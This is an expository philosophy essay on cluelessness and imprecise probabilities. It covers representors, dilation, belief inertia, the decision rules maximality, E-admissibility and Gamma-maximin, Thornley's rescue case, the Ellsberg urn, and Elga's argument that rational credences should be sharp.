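# Sharp and Imprecise Probabilities in the Cluelessness Debate

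## Sets of probabilities and how evidence changes them

In moral philosophy, cluelessness means being unable to say which of two actions has better consequences overall, because their long-run effects are so uncertain. James Lenman raised the worry in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an action's moral status depends only on how good its consequences are. If consequences count, they all count, including those centuries away, most of which nobody can foresee. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) illustrates this with Johann Kühberger, a music director at the cathedral in Passau, who said that he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Ordinary actions also have long-run effects. Helping an old woman across the road delays several people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom that day and which children they conceive,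 and those children's actions have further effects throughout their lives.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, we have no reason to expect an unforeseen effect from one action rather than the other. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her could do so just as plausibly, so the two possibilities cancel in expectation. In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to think that one action's long-run effects will tend to be better and real reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and we cannot tell how to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a malaria charity, whose effects on population size might outweigh the lives it saves. A government deciding whether to go to war is in much the same position. The opposing reasons in these cases differ in kind and do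 not match one for one, so they do not cancel. Greaves thinks that only complex cluelessness is a serious threat, and much of the later debate is about what sort of belief a reasonable person should have in such a case.

### Credences, expected values and representors

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in that outcome.

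Suppose the dictator would make the world worse by an amount V. Someone has credence q that he will appear if and only if she helps the woman, and the same credence q that he will appear if and only if she walks past. The first possibility contributes −qV to the expected value of helping relative to walking past, and the second contributes +qV, so the two cancel however large V is.

This claim is only about expectations, and the actual effects almost certainly do not cancel. Greaves points to random walks. After n independent steps of equal size, each as likely to go up as down, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of n. So unforeseen effects probably determine which action was better, but they give no reason beforehand to choose one over the other.

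Lenman would reject the equal credences because they rest on a principle of indifference, which tells us to spread credence evenly over possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another, and that principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to draw a book from a shelf. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, red gets a credence of 1/2, but if we divide them into n colours, red gets 1/n. Greaves replies that the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted principle. Some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics could hardly do without one, and it clearly applies to two stories that match point for point. That seems right, but because the reply relies on this match, it does not extend to complex cluelessness, where the arguments on either side do not match at all.

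So what should q be there? A sharp credence is a single number. An imprecise credence is a range or set of numbers. The usual way to model imprecise credences is with a representor, the set of probability functions that together represent a person's beliefs. Each function in the set assigns one number to every claim and obeys the ordinary laws of probability. Mogensen writes the person's credence in a claim p as

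C(p) = {c(p) : c in R}

where R is the representor and c is any function in it. In words: collect the numbers that all the functions assign to p. Jennifer Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares the representor to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If every function puts p above 0.5, the person is more confident than not that p is true. If the functions split, she is not, but nor is she more confident that it is false.

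Each function also yields its own expected values. For example, an action might make the world 10 units better if some claim is true and 10 units worse if it is false. A function with credence x in the claim gives the action an expected value of 10x − 10(1 − x), or 20x − 10. If x ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value ranges from −8 to +8, so the functions disagree about whether the action is better than doing nothing. Greaves models complex cluelessness as this kind of disagreement within the representor.

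A representor assigns no weights to the probability functions in it, so it is not a probability distribution over probabilities, though it is easy to misread as one. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn with 50 coins biased 3/4 towards heads and 50 biased 3/4 towards tails. The coin's bias is unknown, but the two possible biases are known to be equally likely. The average chance of heads is 1/2, which is therefore the natural sharp credence in heads. Now suppose the coin comes from a factory that can produce any bias, and there is no information about how often it produces each one. A defender of imprecise credences includes in the representor a function for every bias still open, without weighting them. Because the functions have no weights, they can't be averaged into a single credence.

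### The case from unspecific evidence

One reason to represent beliefs with sets of probabilities is that human beings do not have credences to the tenth decimal place. The philosophers relevant here make the stronger claim that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power should sometimes refuse to settle on a single probability.

The best-known example comes from Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which argues against imprecise probabilities. Elga starts with easy cases. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the results, one's credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. Even thin evidence can make a particular credence clearly right. Hardly anyone knows anything about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, and a credence near 0.5 is plainly right. In the harder case, a stranger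 on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker has no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetry to appeal to. A credence of 0.54 that the next object is toothpaste looks no better than 0.18 or 0.91, so it is tempting to give a range, say from 0.1 to 0.8.

Before arguing that rational credences are always sharp, Elga quotes several people who disagree. Isaac Levi held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence at hand. Peter Walley thought beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, to reflect the lack of information. James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

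Joyce also argues against sharp credences using the coin of unknown bias. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over all the possible biases gives every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, the same probability, 1/101. Their probability for fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. They must therefore think it a definite mistake to bet $100 on rolling a one rather than on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anybody knows enough about the coin to think so.

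Carr replies that a sharp credence can respond to unspecific evidence too, provided that the person also has beliefs about her own credences. She might have a credence of exactly 17/101 in there being fewer than 17 heads, yet be quite unsure whether that is the rational credence. She would then also be unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake. On Carr's account, unspecific evidence makes a person uncertain about what it is rational to believe. Sharp credences can express that uncertainty, because she can be more or less confident of a claim like "0.54 is the rational credence here", just as she can of any other claim.

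Carr also argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to ranges. If no evidence could single out 0.54 for the toothpaste, it is hard to see what evidence could single out the range from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of ranges could allow both, but a defender of sharp credences could likewise allow both 0.54 and 0.55. The defender of ranges could instead insist on the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. But they nearly always are, and it would be absurd to have no more confidence in one everyday claim than in another. Or she could say that the edges of the range are vague, and give functions near the middle more weight than functions near the ends. Carr thinks this is the most natural reply but that it gives up the imprecise view, because the weights look just like credences about which credences are rational.

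The point about edges is a good one, and defenders of ranges have no easy answer to it. But Carr does not supply a number. On this view, the onlooker should withhold judgment about which credence in toothpaste is rational, and Carr concedes that the view would undermine itself if it also specified one. Yet on the simplest version of the view, the onlooker acts on whatever credence she has. This hardly matters for a bet on toothpaste, but someone choosing between two actions with enormous and disputed long-run effects may find that a credence of 0.49 favours one and 0.51 the other, so two people with the same evidence could choose differently. Greaves describes a sceptic who accepts this and thinks that no special problem remains once each person has somehow settled on a credence and worked out the expected values. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right.

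### Dilation

When a person with a sharp credence gets new evidence, she replaces her credence in a claim with her credence in it given the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard rule for representors is to update each function in the set this way, dropping any that gave the evidence a probability of zero.

Evidence often narrows the range of credences, as one would hope. Suppose the credence in a hypothesis runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and an observation arrives that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's odds by nine. The lowest credence rises from 0.1 (odds of 1:9) to 0.5 (1:1), and the highest from 0.9 (9:1) to about 0.99 (81:1).

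Learning something can widen an imprecise credence instead of narrowing it, and when this happens whichever way the evidence turns out, it is called dilation. A sharp credence can dilate too, since a single number is a range of zero width. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld were the first to notice the effect, in response to a 1967 paper by I. J. Good on the value of free information, and Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993. Roger White made dilation a central objection to imprecise credences in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" (2010), using an example about a coin.

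Suppose a fair coin has been tossed, so every function in the representor assigns heads (H) a credence of 1/2. P is an unrelated claim about which the evidence is poor, and the functions' credences in P range from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who has seen the coin and knows whether P is true then truthfully announces either "heads if and only if P" (M, for "match") or that exactly one of H and P is true.

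Take a single function c from the representor, with c(P) = x. Since the coin has nothing to do with P, the probabilities multiply:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |

M is true in the top left and bottom right cells, so c(M) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives the new credence in heads:

c(H given M) = c(H and M) / c(M) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

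After the opposite announcement, the same steps with the top right cell give

c(H given not-M) = ((1 − x)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − x

Now let x take every value from 0.1 to 0.9. If the announcement is M, the credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the announcement is the opposite, the credence in heads is 1 − x, which covers the same range.

So a person who knows that the coin is fair loses her definite opinion about it when she hears that the result matches the truth of a claim she knows almost nothing about. She would have lost it whatever the announcement was, and she could have worked this out beforehand. White thinks this is absurd. He argues that the announcement is no evidence about the coin, so her credence in H should stay at 1/2, and no evidence about P, so her credence in P should not change either. But once she knows M, she knows that H and P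 are either both true or both false, so she must have the same credence in each. Her credence in P must therefore have been a sharp 1/2 all along. White concludes that the case refutes imprecise credences and supports the principle of indifference.

### The replies to White

Joyce rejects the first step. An announcement can be uninformative about the coin in two ways. It might be independent of the coin, which means that c(H given M) equals 1/2 on every function in the set, or the person might not know whether it favors heads or tails. White's coin is a case of the second kind. A person with a sharp credence of 0.9 in P who hears that the coin matches P should become 0.9 confident of heads, and a person with a credence of 0.1 should become 0.1 confident. The announcement is therefore strong evidence about the coin, but whether it favors heads or tails depends on P, so someone with no definite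 view about P has no definite view about which it favors.

Pedersen and Wheeler support this with a general result in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014). They measure the dependence between two events by dividing the probability that both happen by the product of their separate probabilities. A ratio of 1 means independence, a higher ratio means positive correlation, and a lower ratio means negative correlation. They prove that dilation happens only where the two events are negatively correlated on the functions at the bottom of the new range and positively correlated on the functions at the top. If the events are independent on every function, there is no dilation. In White's case the ratio for H and M is (x/2) divided by 1/4, which is 2x. It runs from 0.2 to 1.8 and equals 1 only on the function where x is 1/2. The coin is therefore not independent of the announcement, although it is independent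 of P, and White's example relies on how easily independence from P is mistaken for independence from the announcement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the range as the whole belief, and the case also looks less strange once one avoids this mistake. After either announcement, the credence in heads runs from 0.1 to 0.9, but the two sets of functions differ. After M, each function gives H the same number as P. After the opposite announcement, each gives H one minus the number it gives P. If the person later finds out that P is true, she will be certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second. She has therefore learned a good deal from the announcement, even though the range does not show it.

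Pedersen and Wheeler agree only partly with Joyce. Their uncontroversial example of dilation has two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The credence in heads is 1/2 for each toss, and the credence that both land heads ranges from 0 to 1/2. Learning that the second toss landed heads widens the credence in heads on the first toss to the full range from 0 to 1, because the second toss might always match the first or always differ from it. They say this widening is reasonable. In White's case, with a second coin of unknown bias in place of P, they think a person may agree with Joyce that the announcement and the first coin are dependent and still treat the announcement as irrelevant to heads. With sharp credences, if one event is irrelevant to another, the second is also irrelevant to the first. This need not hold for imprecise credences,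 so heads can be relevant to the announcement even if the announcement is irrelevant to heads.

This is ingenious, but anyone who wants one representor and one rule for updating it cannot use it. A single function that gives H, M and "H given M" a credence of 1/2 each must also give P a credence of 1/2, which is White's conclusion. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this by building the set of functions differently for the question about heads and the question about the announcement.

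Their practical argument does not settle the question either. They imagine a long series of one-euro bets that count only when the two coins match. They show that a person who guesses heads or tails by flipping another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the second coin's bias. But she would break even with any credence in heads. And if her credence stays at 1/2, always guessing heads should look just as good to her, yet an opponent who knows she always guesses heads can bankrupt her by choosing a second coin that favours tails. Joyce's simpler answer is to keep the standard rule and accept the dilation.

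### When more evidence does not help

Accepting dilation means giving up the assumption that more evidence makes an imprecise belief more precise. For sharp credences, free information is always worth having before a decision, at least in expectation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) observe in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result. Under some decision rules, a person would even pay to avoid learning something. An altruist also cannot assume that research will reduce her uncertainty about the far future. For example, learning that a programme will succeed if and only if some murky claim about the next century is true could turn a sharp credence in its success into a very wide one.

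Bayesians often defend their starting credences by saying that these "wash out" as evidence builds up. Stewart and Nielsen report in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that earlier writers on dilation contrasted it with these long-run results. But Seidenfeld, Wasserman and Timothy Herron showed in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that dilation also occurs in the long run in certain statistical models.

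Evidence can also leave a range of credences unchanged. Suppose the credence in a hypothesis includes every number strictly between 0 and 1, and the nine-to-one observation arrives again. Every function moves up, but for any credence between 0 and 1, some function started low enough to land on it, so the range stays the same. A hundred such observations would not change it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Both White and Aron Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, use it as an objection to imprecise credences that rest on the argument from unspecific evidence. If the representor should contain every function compatible with the evidence, then when the evidence is very poor it will contain nearly every function, and the range will be too wide for learning to be possible. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, answers that inertia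 is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 does respond to evidence, as the arithmetic above showed. But anyone who adopts that range has to explain why it excludes the functions below 0.1, which is Carr's question about the edges again.

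## Three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

The standard advice for someone with sharp credences is to choose an action with the highest expected value. Mogensen points out that this presupposes a single probability function. With a representor, which is a set of such functions, each action has a set of expected values, and "the action with the highest expected value" is undefined unless the same action ranks first on every function.

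She could pick one function and use it to decide, but her decision may depend on which one she picks. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails is best if the chance of heads is below 2/5, the bet on heads is best if it is above 2/3, and the third bet is best in between. Both thresholds fall within the range, so an arbitrary choice of function would determine which bet she takes.

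### The rules

Write EV_c(a) for the expected value of action a on a function c in the representor R.

Maximality permits an action unless some one alternative has higher expected value on every function:

a is permissible if and only if there is no available b such that EV_c(b) > EV_c(a) for every c in R.

It is often called Sen–Walley maximality, after the economist Amartya Sen and Peter Walley.

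E-admissibility is Isaac Levi's rule, and the E stands for "expectation". It permits an action only if the action has the highest expected value, or ties for it, on at least one function:

a is permissible if and only if there is some c in R such that EV_c(a) ≥ EV_c(b) for every available b.

Mogensen calls E-admissibility the liberal rule, although it is stricter than maximality. E-admissibility permits an action only if there is a probability function in the set on which it does at least as well as every rival. Maximality also requires the action to do at least as well as each rival on some function, but the function can differ from rival to rival.

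Gamma-maximin compares the worst cases:

a is permissible if and only if the lowest value of EV_c(a) across R is at least as high as the lowest value of EV_c(b), for every available b.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended a version of this in 1982. According to Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), their version grades each probability function for reliability and counts only the sufficiently reliable ones. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the same idea in 1989.

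Troffaes proves that maximality permits every option that either of the other rules permits. If b has a higher expected value than a on every function, then a is not the best on any of them, and its worst case is also lower than b's. All three rules reduce to maximising expected value when the representor contains a single function. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that, under any of the three rules, bets that a person clearly prefers individually to not betting never combine to guarantee a loss. The choice between the rules therefore has to rest on something other than avoiding guaranteed losses.

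### The rescue case

In 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used a simple case to show how much the rules can differ. Someone is clueless about a claim, X, so her credence in it ranges from, say, 0.005 to 0.995. She can take a bet that saves 100 people if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 people if X is false, or save one person for sure. On a probability function that gives X a credence of x, the two bets save an expected 100x and 100(1 − x) lives, and the sure rescue saves 1.

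Maximality permits all three options. The bet on X is far better than the sure rescue for most values of x, but at x = 0.005 it is worth only half a life. The bet against X does equally badly at the other end of the range, so neither bet beats the sure rescue for every value of x.

E-admissibility forbids the sure rescue because it does not have the highest expected value on any function in the representor. On every function, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 50 lives or more. Gamma-maximin requires the sure rescue because its lowest expected value is 1 life, while the lowest for each bet is 0.5.

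Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save just the one person, at least if only the consequences matter. Any probability function that gives one bet a low expected value gives the other a very high one. It is hard to disagree with Thornley, and Gamma-maximin's verdict seems especially bad here. Mogensen objects that the rule makes people act as if the worst estimate of each action were correct, which may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

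Maximality can be defended on the principle that it implies no preference between two actions when the probability functions disagree about them. Under E-admissibility, the comparison between two actions depends on what else is available. Without the bet against X, the sure rescue would be permissible again, since it beats the bet on X wherever x is below 0.01. Mogensen counts this dependence as a drawback.

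### Adding a coin

Now suppose she also has a fair coin, which has nothing to do with X. She can commit to betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. This is a mixed action, and its expected value is

½ × 100x + ½ × 100(1 − x) = 50

on every function. She still has no idea whether X is true, but her ignorance no longer affects the value of what she is doing. The table gives the verdicts before and after she gets the coin.

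| Rule | Two bets and the sure rescue | With the coin flip added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Permits all three | Permits both bets and the flip; forbids the sure rescue |
| E-admissibility | Permits both bets; forbids the sure rescue | Permits both bets and the flip; forbids the sure rescue |
| Gamma-maximin | Requires the sure rescue | Requires the flip |

Under E-admissibility, the flip is only just permissible, because it ties with both bets at x = 1/2. Adding the flip has a larger effect under maximality, which now forbids the sure rescue because a single alternative, the flip, beats it by 49 lives on every probability function. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since a device that picks the bet on X nine times out of ten is still worth at least 10.4 lives on every function.

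This is an instance of a general result. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved it for games: if a strategy is not a best response to any belief about what the other players will do, some mixed strategy is better whatever they do. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, notes that Pearce was not the first to discover this, since the statistician Abraham Wald had found a related theorem in the 1940s. For representors, if there are finitely many actions and the representor is closed and convex, then for each nowhere-optimal action, some mixed action beats it on every function.

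Both Wald and Pearce relied on the minimax theorem from game theory. The argument starts with a nowhere-optimal action N and a game in which one player picks an action and an opponent picks a function from the representor. The player scores the expected value of her action minus that of N, on the opponent's function. If she sees the function before she picks, she can always score above zero, because on every function some action beats N. By the minimax theorem, she can guarantee the same minimum score without seeing the function, provided she can mix her actions. The mixture that guarantees this score therefore beats N on every function. In the rescue case, the opponent's best choice is x = 1/2, which limits her to 49, and the coin flip guarantees her 49.

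Conversely, no mixture can beat an E-admissible action on every probability function. The action is best on at least one function, and on that function a mixture's expected value is an average of values that are no higher. So once mixed actions are available, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same actions.

The condition that the representor be convex matters. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the representor contained only the two functions x = 0.005 and x = 0.995, and the sure rescue saved 60 people instead of one. On each function one of the bets is worth 99.5, so the sure rescue is nowhere-optimal. But any mixture of the two bets has values on the two functions that add up to 100, so no mixture can beat the sure rescue on both. If the representor also contained the functions in between, the sure rescue would be the best action at x =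 1/2. It is debatable whether a representor should be convex. Someone who knows that an urn holds ten marbles also knows that the chance of drawing a black one is a whole number of tenths, and might see no reason to include the values in between.

A closed set includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three actions where the representor lacks part of its boundary. The third action would have tied for best only on functions in the missing part, so it is nowhere-optimal, yet no mixture of the other two beats it on every function in the representor. Requiring closure seems much less troubling in practice, since hardly anyone has views about whether the endpoints of her credences belong to the range.

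### Would she stick with the coin?

Jesse Clifton objects to being required to prefer the coin flip. Before the toss, the person prefers it to the sure rescue, but she knows she will lose this preference as soon as the coin lands. She will then be left with either the bet on X or the bet against X, and she prefers neither to saving one person for sure. Clifton thinks nobody should have to prefer a mixture of two actions to a third action when she prefers neither of the two to the third, because this is a kind of inconsistency over time. Clifton offers no repair and expects that any repair would have serious drawbacks of its own.

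Thornley agrees that the implication is counterintuitive and points out a worse one. In the rescue case, a device with a 90% chance of saving nobody and a 5% chance of each bet is worth 5 lives on every function, so the person has to prefer it to saving one person for sure. But anyone who rejects such preferences must also reject something that looks hard to deny, such as the principle that one action is preferable to another if it has higher expected value on every function in the representor. Thornley adds that some preferences of this kind are reasonable. Someone who is indifferent between helping Amy and Bobby might still prefer to toss a coin, because that is fairer.

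Thornley's other reply is that nobody has to flip the coin. The mixture shows that the sure rescue is a mistake, and the person can then take one of the bets. If a bet is the only best action on some probability function, then on that function every mixture that could result in a different action is worth less than the bet. So she can always choose an action that no mixture beats, and she has no plan to abandon later.

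One possible repair is to enlarge the representor until the flip no longer beats the sure rescue. The added probability functions would have to link the coin to X, so that X is almost certainly false if the coin lands heads and almost certainly true if it lands tails. Thornley finds the idea promising but doubts it can be justified, since no amount of reflection would lead her to believe in such a link.

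Thornley's reply that the person need not use the coin answers the practical part of the objection. But the argument that the sure rescue is a mistake still depends on a preference she would no longer have after the toss, and a defender of maximality could reasonably refuse to rely on that. E-admissibility forbids the sure rescue without any coin, so Clifton's objection threatens only the argument from maximality to the same verdict. The problem is worse for Gamma-maximin. Maximality allows her to go through with her bet after the toss, whereas Gamma-maximin would require her to switch to the sure rescue if she still could, since its worst case is better than that of either bet.

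It may seem odd to forbid an action because of a mixture that nobody has thought of. Thornley asks us to imagine someone who remembers once finding an option better than B but cannot remember what it was. Choosing B would still seem wrong. The example is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the forgotten option is still open to her.

### The Ellsberg urn

When there are only two actions, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, even without a coin. Maximality forbids A if B has higher expected value on every probability function. E-admissibility forbids A if no probability function gives A at least as high an expected value as B, which is the same condition.

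This causes trouble for one of Mogensen's arguments against E-admissibility, which uses an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The first choice is between $100 if a red ball is drawn and $100 if a black ball is drawn. The second, on another draw from the same urn, is between $100 on red or yellow and $100 on black or yellow. Many people choose red in the first and black or yellow in the second, which are the bets with known odds. No single probability function favours both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility rules this pattern out while maximality allows it.

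But each choice is between two options, so E-admissibility and maximality cannot disagree about either. In the representor, b ranges from 0 to 2/3. E-admissibility permits the bet on red because b is low on some functions, and the bet on black or yellow because b is high on others. Maximality permits the same pattern, but neither rule recommends it, because the functions disagree in both choices about whether the bet with known odds is better.

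The rules can come apart only if we assess the two choices together, as a single choice between four combinations:

| First bet | Second bet | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Black or yellow | 100 |
| Red | Red or yellow | 133⅓ − 100b |
| Black | Black or yellow | 66⅔ + 100b |
| Black | Red or yellow | 100 |

The top row shows the popular pattern. The second row is better when b is below 1/3, and the third row is better when b is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 all four are equal, so E-admissibility still permits the popular pattern. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, discusses other rules that depend on this tie and argues that the tie is not enough. People who like known odds would presumably still choose red if the bet on black paid slightly more, but even a tiny bonus breaks the tie.

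Suppose the bet on black pays $101. The popular pattern is then nowhere-optimal, and E-admissibility forbids it as a combined choice. Maximality still permits it, but only because of the function where b is zero. On every other function, the bottom row, now worth 100 + b, is worth more than 100. If the person knew that at least one ball was black, maximality would forbid the pattern too. The urn example is therefore a weak reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility.

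Gamma-maximin favours known odds. If we take the choices one at a time, the lowest expected payoffs are $33⅓ for red against $0 for black, and $66⅔ for black or yellow against $33⅓ for red or yellow, so the rule requires the popular pattern. Bradley thinks a good rule should permit this pattern but not require it.

### Paying not to know

Gamma-maximin also has a cost that appears when evidence dilates a credence. In White's example, the announcement about whether a fair coin matches the obscure claim P spreads the credence in heads from 1/2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Now add a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the announcement it is worth

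½ × 12 − ½ × 10 = $1

on every function, so the person accepts it. After the announcement, a function with credence h in heads values the bet at 22h − 10 dollars. This runs from −$7.80 to +$9.80. Gamma-maximin compares −$7.80 with the $0 from not betting and tells her to refuse, whichever announcement she hears.

She can work out in advance that she will refuse the bet and end up with nothing if she listens, but will take a bet worth $1 if she covers her ears. She should therefore pay anything up to a dollar not to hear the announcement, even though it is free and relevant to the bet. Elga credits Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that the rule can require this.

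Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad*, explain the result by treating the representor as a committee. A member whose credence in P is 0.9 would welcome the announcement if she alone were in charge, because she would bet if she heard that the coin matches P and refuse if she heard that it does not. This plan is worth half of $9.80, or $4.90, which is much more than $1. A member with a credence of 0.1 would be just as keen to hear the announcement, but would follow the opposite plan. However, the committee makes the later decision, and both members know that it will refuse the bet whatever it hears, so both vote to stay ignorant.

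Maximality does better, though not perfectly. After the announcement, it permits both betting and refusing, since betting has the higher expected value on some of the functions and refusing has it on others. Before the announcement, the member with a credence of 0.9 cannot predict whether the committee will bet. For her, listening could be worth anything from −$3.90, if the committee bets only when she would refuse, to $4.90, if it follows her plan. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than $1. Neither option is clearly better, so maximality permits the person either to listen or to pay not to.

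Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. Their proof builds on I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected value for someone with sharp credences. This means that according to each probability function in the set, some plan for using the evidence is at least as good as staying ignorant. Maximality permits every step of that plan when the time comes, so staying ignorant cannot be better for every way the person might make the later choices. The same reasoning applies to E-admissibility.

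They think this is the most anyone with imprecise credences can hope for, and they argue that every plausible rule for such credences sometimes permits paying to avoid evidence. They therefore weaken the usual principle so that it excludes only rules that can require avoiding free evidence. Gamma-maximin fails even this weaker test. Someone who thinks that paying to stay ignorant is always irrational will find the weaker principle inadequate and will take their argument as a reason to have sharp credences.

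## Elga's argument that probabilities should be sharp

Imprecise credences seem to allow another bad series of choices besides paying to avoid free evidence. Elga describes a simpler one, in which the person learns nothing along the way, and concludes from it that a perfectly rational person has only sharp credences.

### Two bets

Let H be some claim about which the evidence is poor. A bookmaker offers two bets on it, the second immediately after the first:

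| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

The person knows from the start that she will be offered both bets. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will not change her mind about H between the bets. Elga's main premise is that she must take at least one bet. Taking neither leaves her $5 worse off than taking both, whether or not H is true, and she can see this in advance. She need not take both, since someone very confident of H might reasonably want Bet B alone.

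Someone with a sharp credence p in H always satisfies the premise. The bets' expected values are

EV(A) = −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

EV(B) = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

The two expected values add up to $5 for every p, so at least one bet is always worth $2.50 or more. She wants Bet A if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so she wants at least one of them whatever p is.

Now suppose that her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 on the function that gives H a probability of 0.1 and −$5 on the one that gives it 0.8. For Bet B, the values are −$7.50 and $10. If she applies maximality or E-admissibility to each bet as it is offered, she may refuse Bet A because some functions put H above 0.6, and then refuse Bet B because others put it below 0.4. No single function supports both refusals, but neither rule requires one that does. She may therefore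 turn down both bets, even though together they guarantee her $5.

The range can be narrow, say from 0.50 to 0.52. Suppose one ticket costs $50.50 and pays $100 if H is true, and another costs $48.50 and pays $100 if H is false. Each costs more than it is worth on some function in the representor, so she may refuse each, yet together they cost $99 and are certain to pay $100. Elga notes that there is some pair of bets like this for anyone with an imprecise credence in anything.

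Elga admits that he has no further argument for the main premise and asks readers to picture someone refusing both bets. Isaac Levi recognized that his own view permits refusing both, and he accepted this. He thought that a person need not use the same probability function in two different decisions, and that requiring her to do so would make her judgments too rigid over time. His point is much less convincing when the bets are seconds apart and she knew about both before the first, though it may be fair for decisions a year apart.

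### Rules that forbid refusing both

A defender of imprecise credences therefore needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets. Elga adds that the rule should still leave Bet B optional for someone who was never offered Bet A, since otherwise her imprecise credence would make no difference to what she may do.

Under the midpoint rule, she bets as if her credence were the middle of its range, here 0.45. She would then take both bets. But if a ticket pays $100 when H is true, she would also have to value it at exactly $45. Elga asks how evidence too poor to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 could justify a price of exactly $45.

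The midpoint rule turned out to be even worse than that. Elga had written that it makes people bet just as if they had sharp credences, but he withdrew this claim in his 2012 errata because Sarah Moss had found a counterexample. To construct one, suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a person's representor contains every way of dividing credence among them. For each candidate, there is a ticket that pays $100 if that candidate wins. The credence in each candidate's winning ranges from 0 to 1, so the midpoint rule values each ticket at $50. The three tickets are then valued at $150 in total, whereas anyone with coherent sharp credences would value them at $100, because exactly one will pay.

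Another proposal is that acting narrows a person's credences. When she refuses Bet A, she drops the functions that favoured accepting it, so her credence in H narrows to the range from 0.6 to 0.8 and she has to accept Bet B. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without any new evidence. Someone unsure about rain might reasonably put on either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make them confident of rain, and the jacket would make them confident of a dry day.

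The agent might instead leave her beliefs alone, plan to accept Bet B when she refuses Bet A, and then keep to the plan. Or she might hold that each refusal is permissible but that refusing both bets is not. Elga rejects both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence about rain. In one situation, Sally has just refused Bet A. In another, she has only ever heard of Bet B. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both, and so are her options: she can accept Bet B and either win $15 or lose $10, or refuse it and keep what she has. Elga infers that rationality must require the same of her in both situations. But both proposals allow her to refuse Bet B when it comes alone and not when she has already refused Bet A.

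One could reply that refusing would break her plan. Elga answers that if breaking plans upsets Sally, then she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If it doesn't upset her, he argues, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

### The rule that escapes

Elga originally listed Gärdenfors and Sahlin's version of Gamma-maximin among the rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. He conceded in the errata that this was a mistake, after corresponding at length with Teddy Seidenfeld and reading a manuscript by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga's argument in *Unsharp sharpness*.

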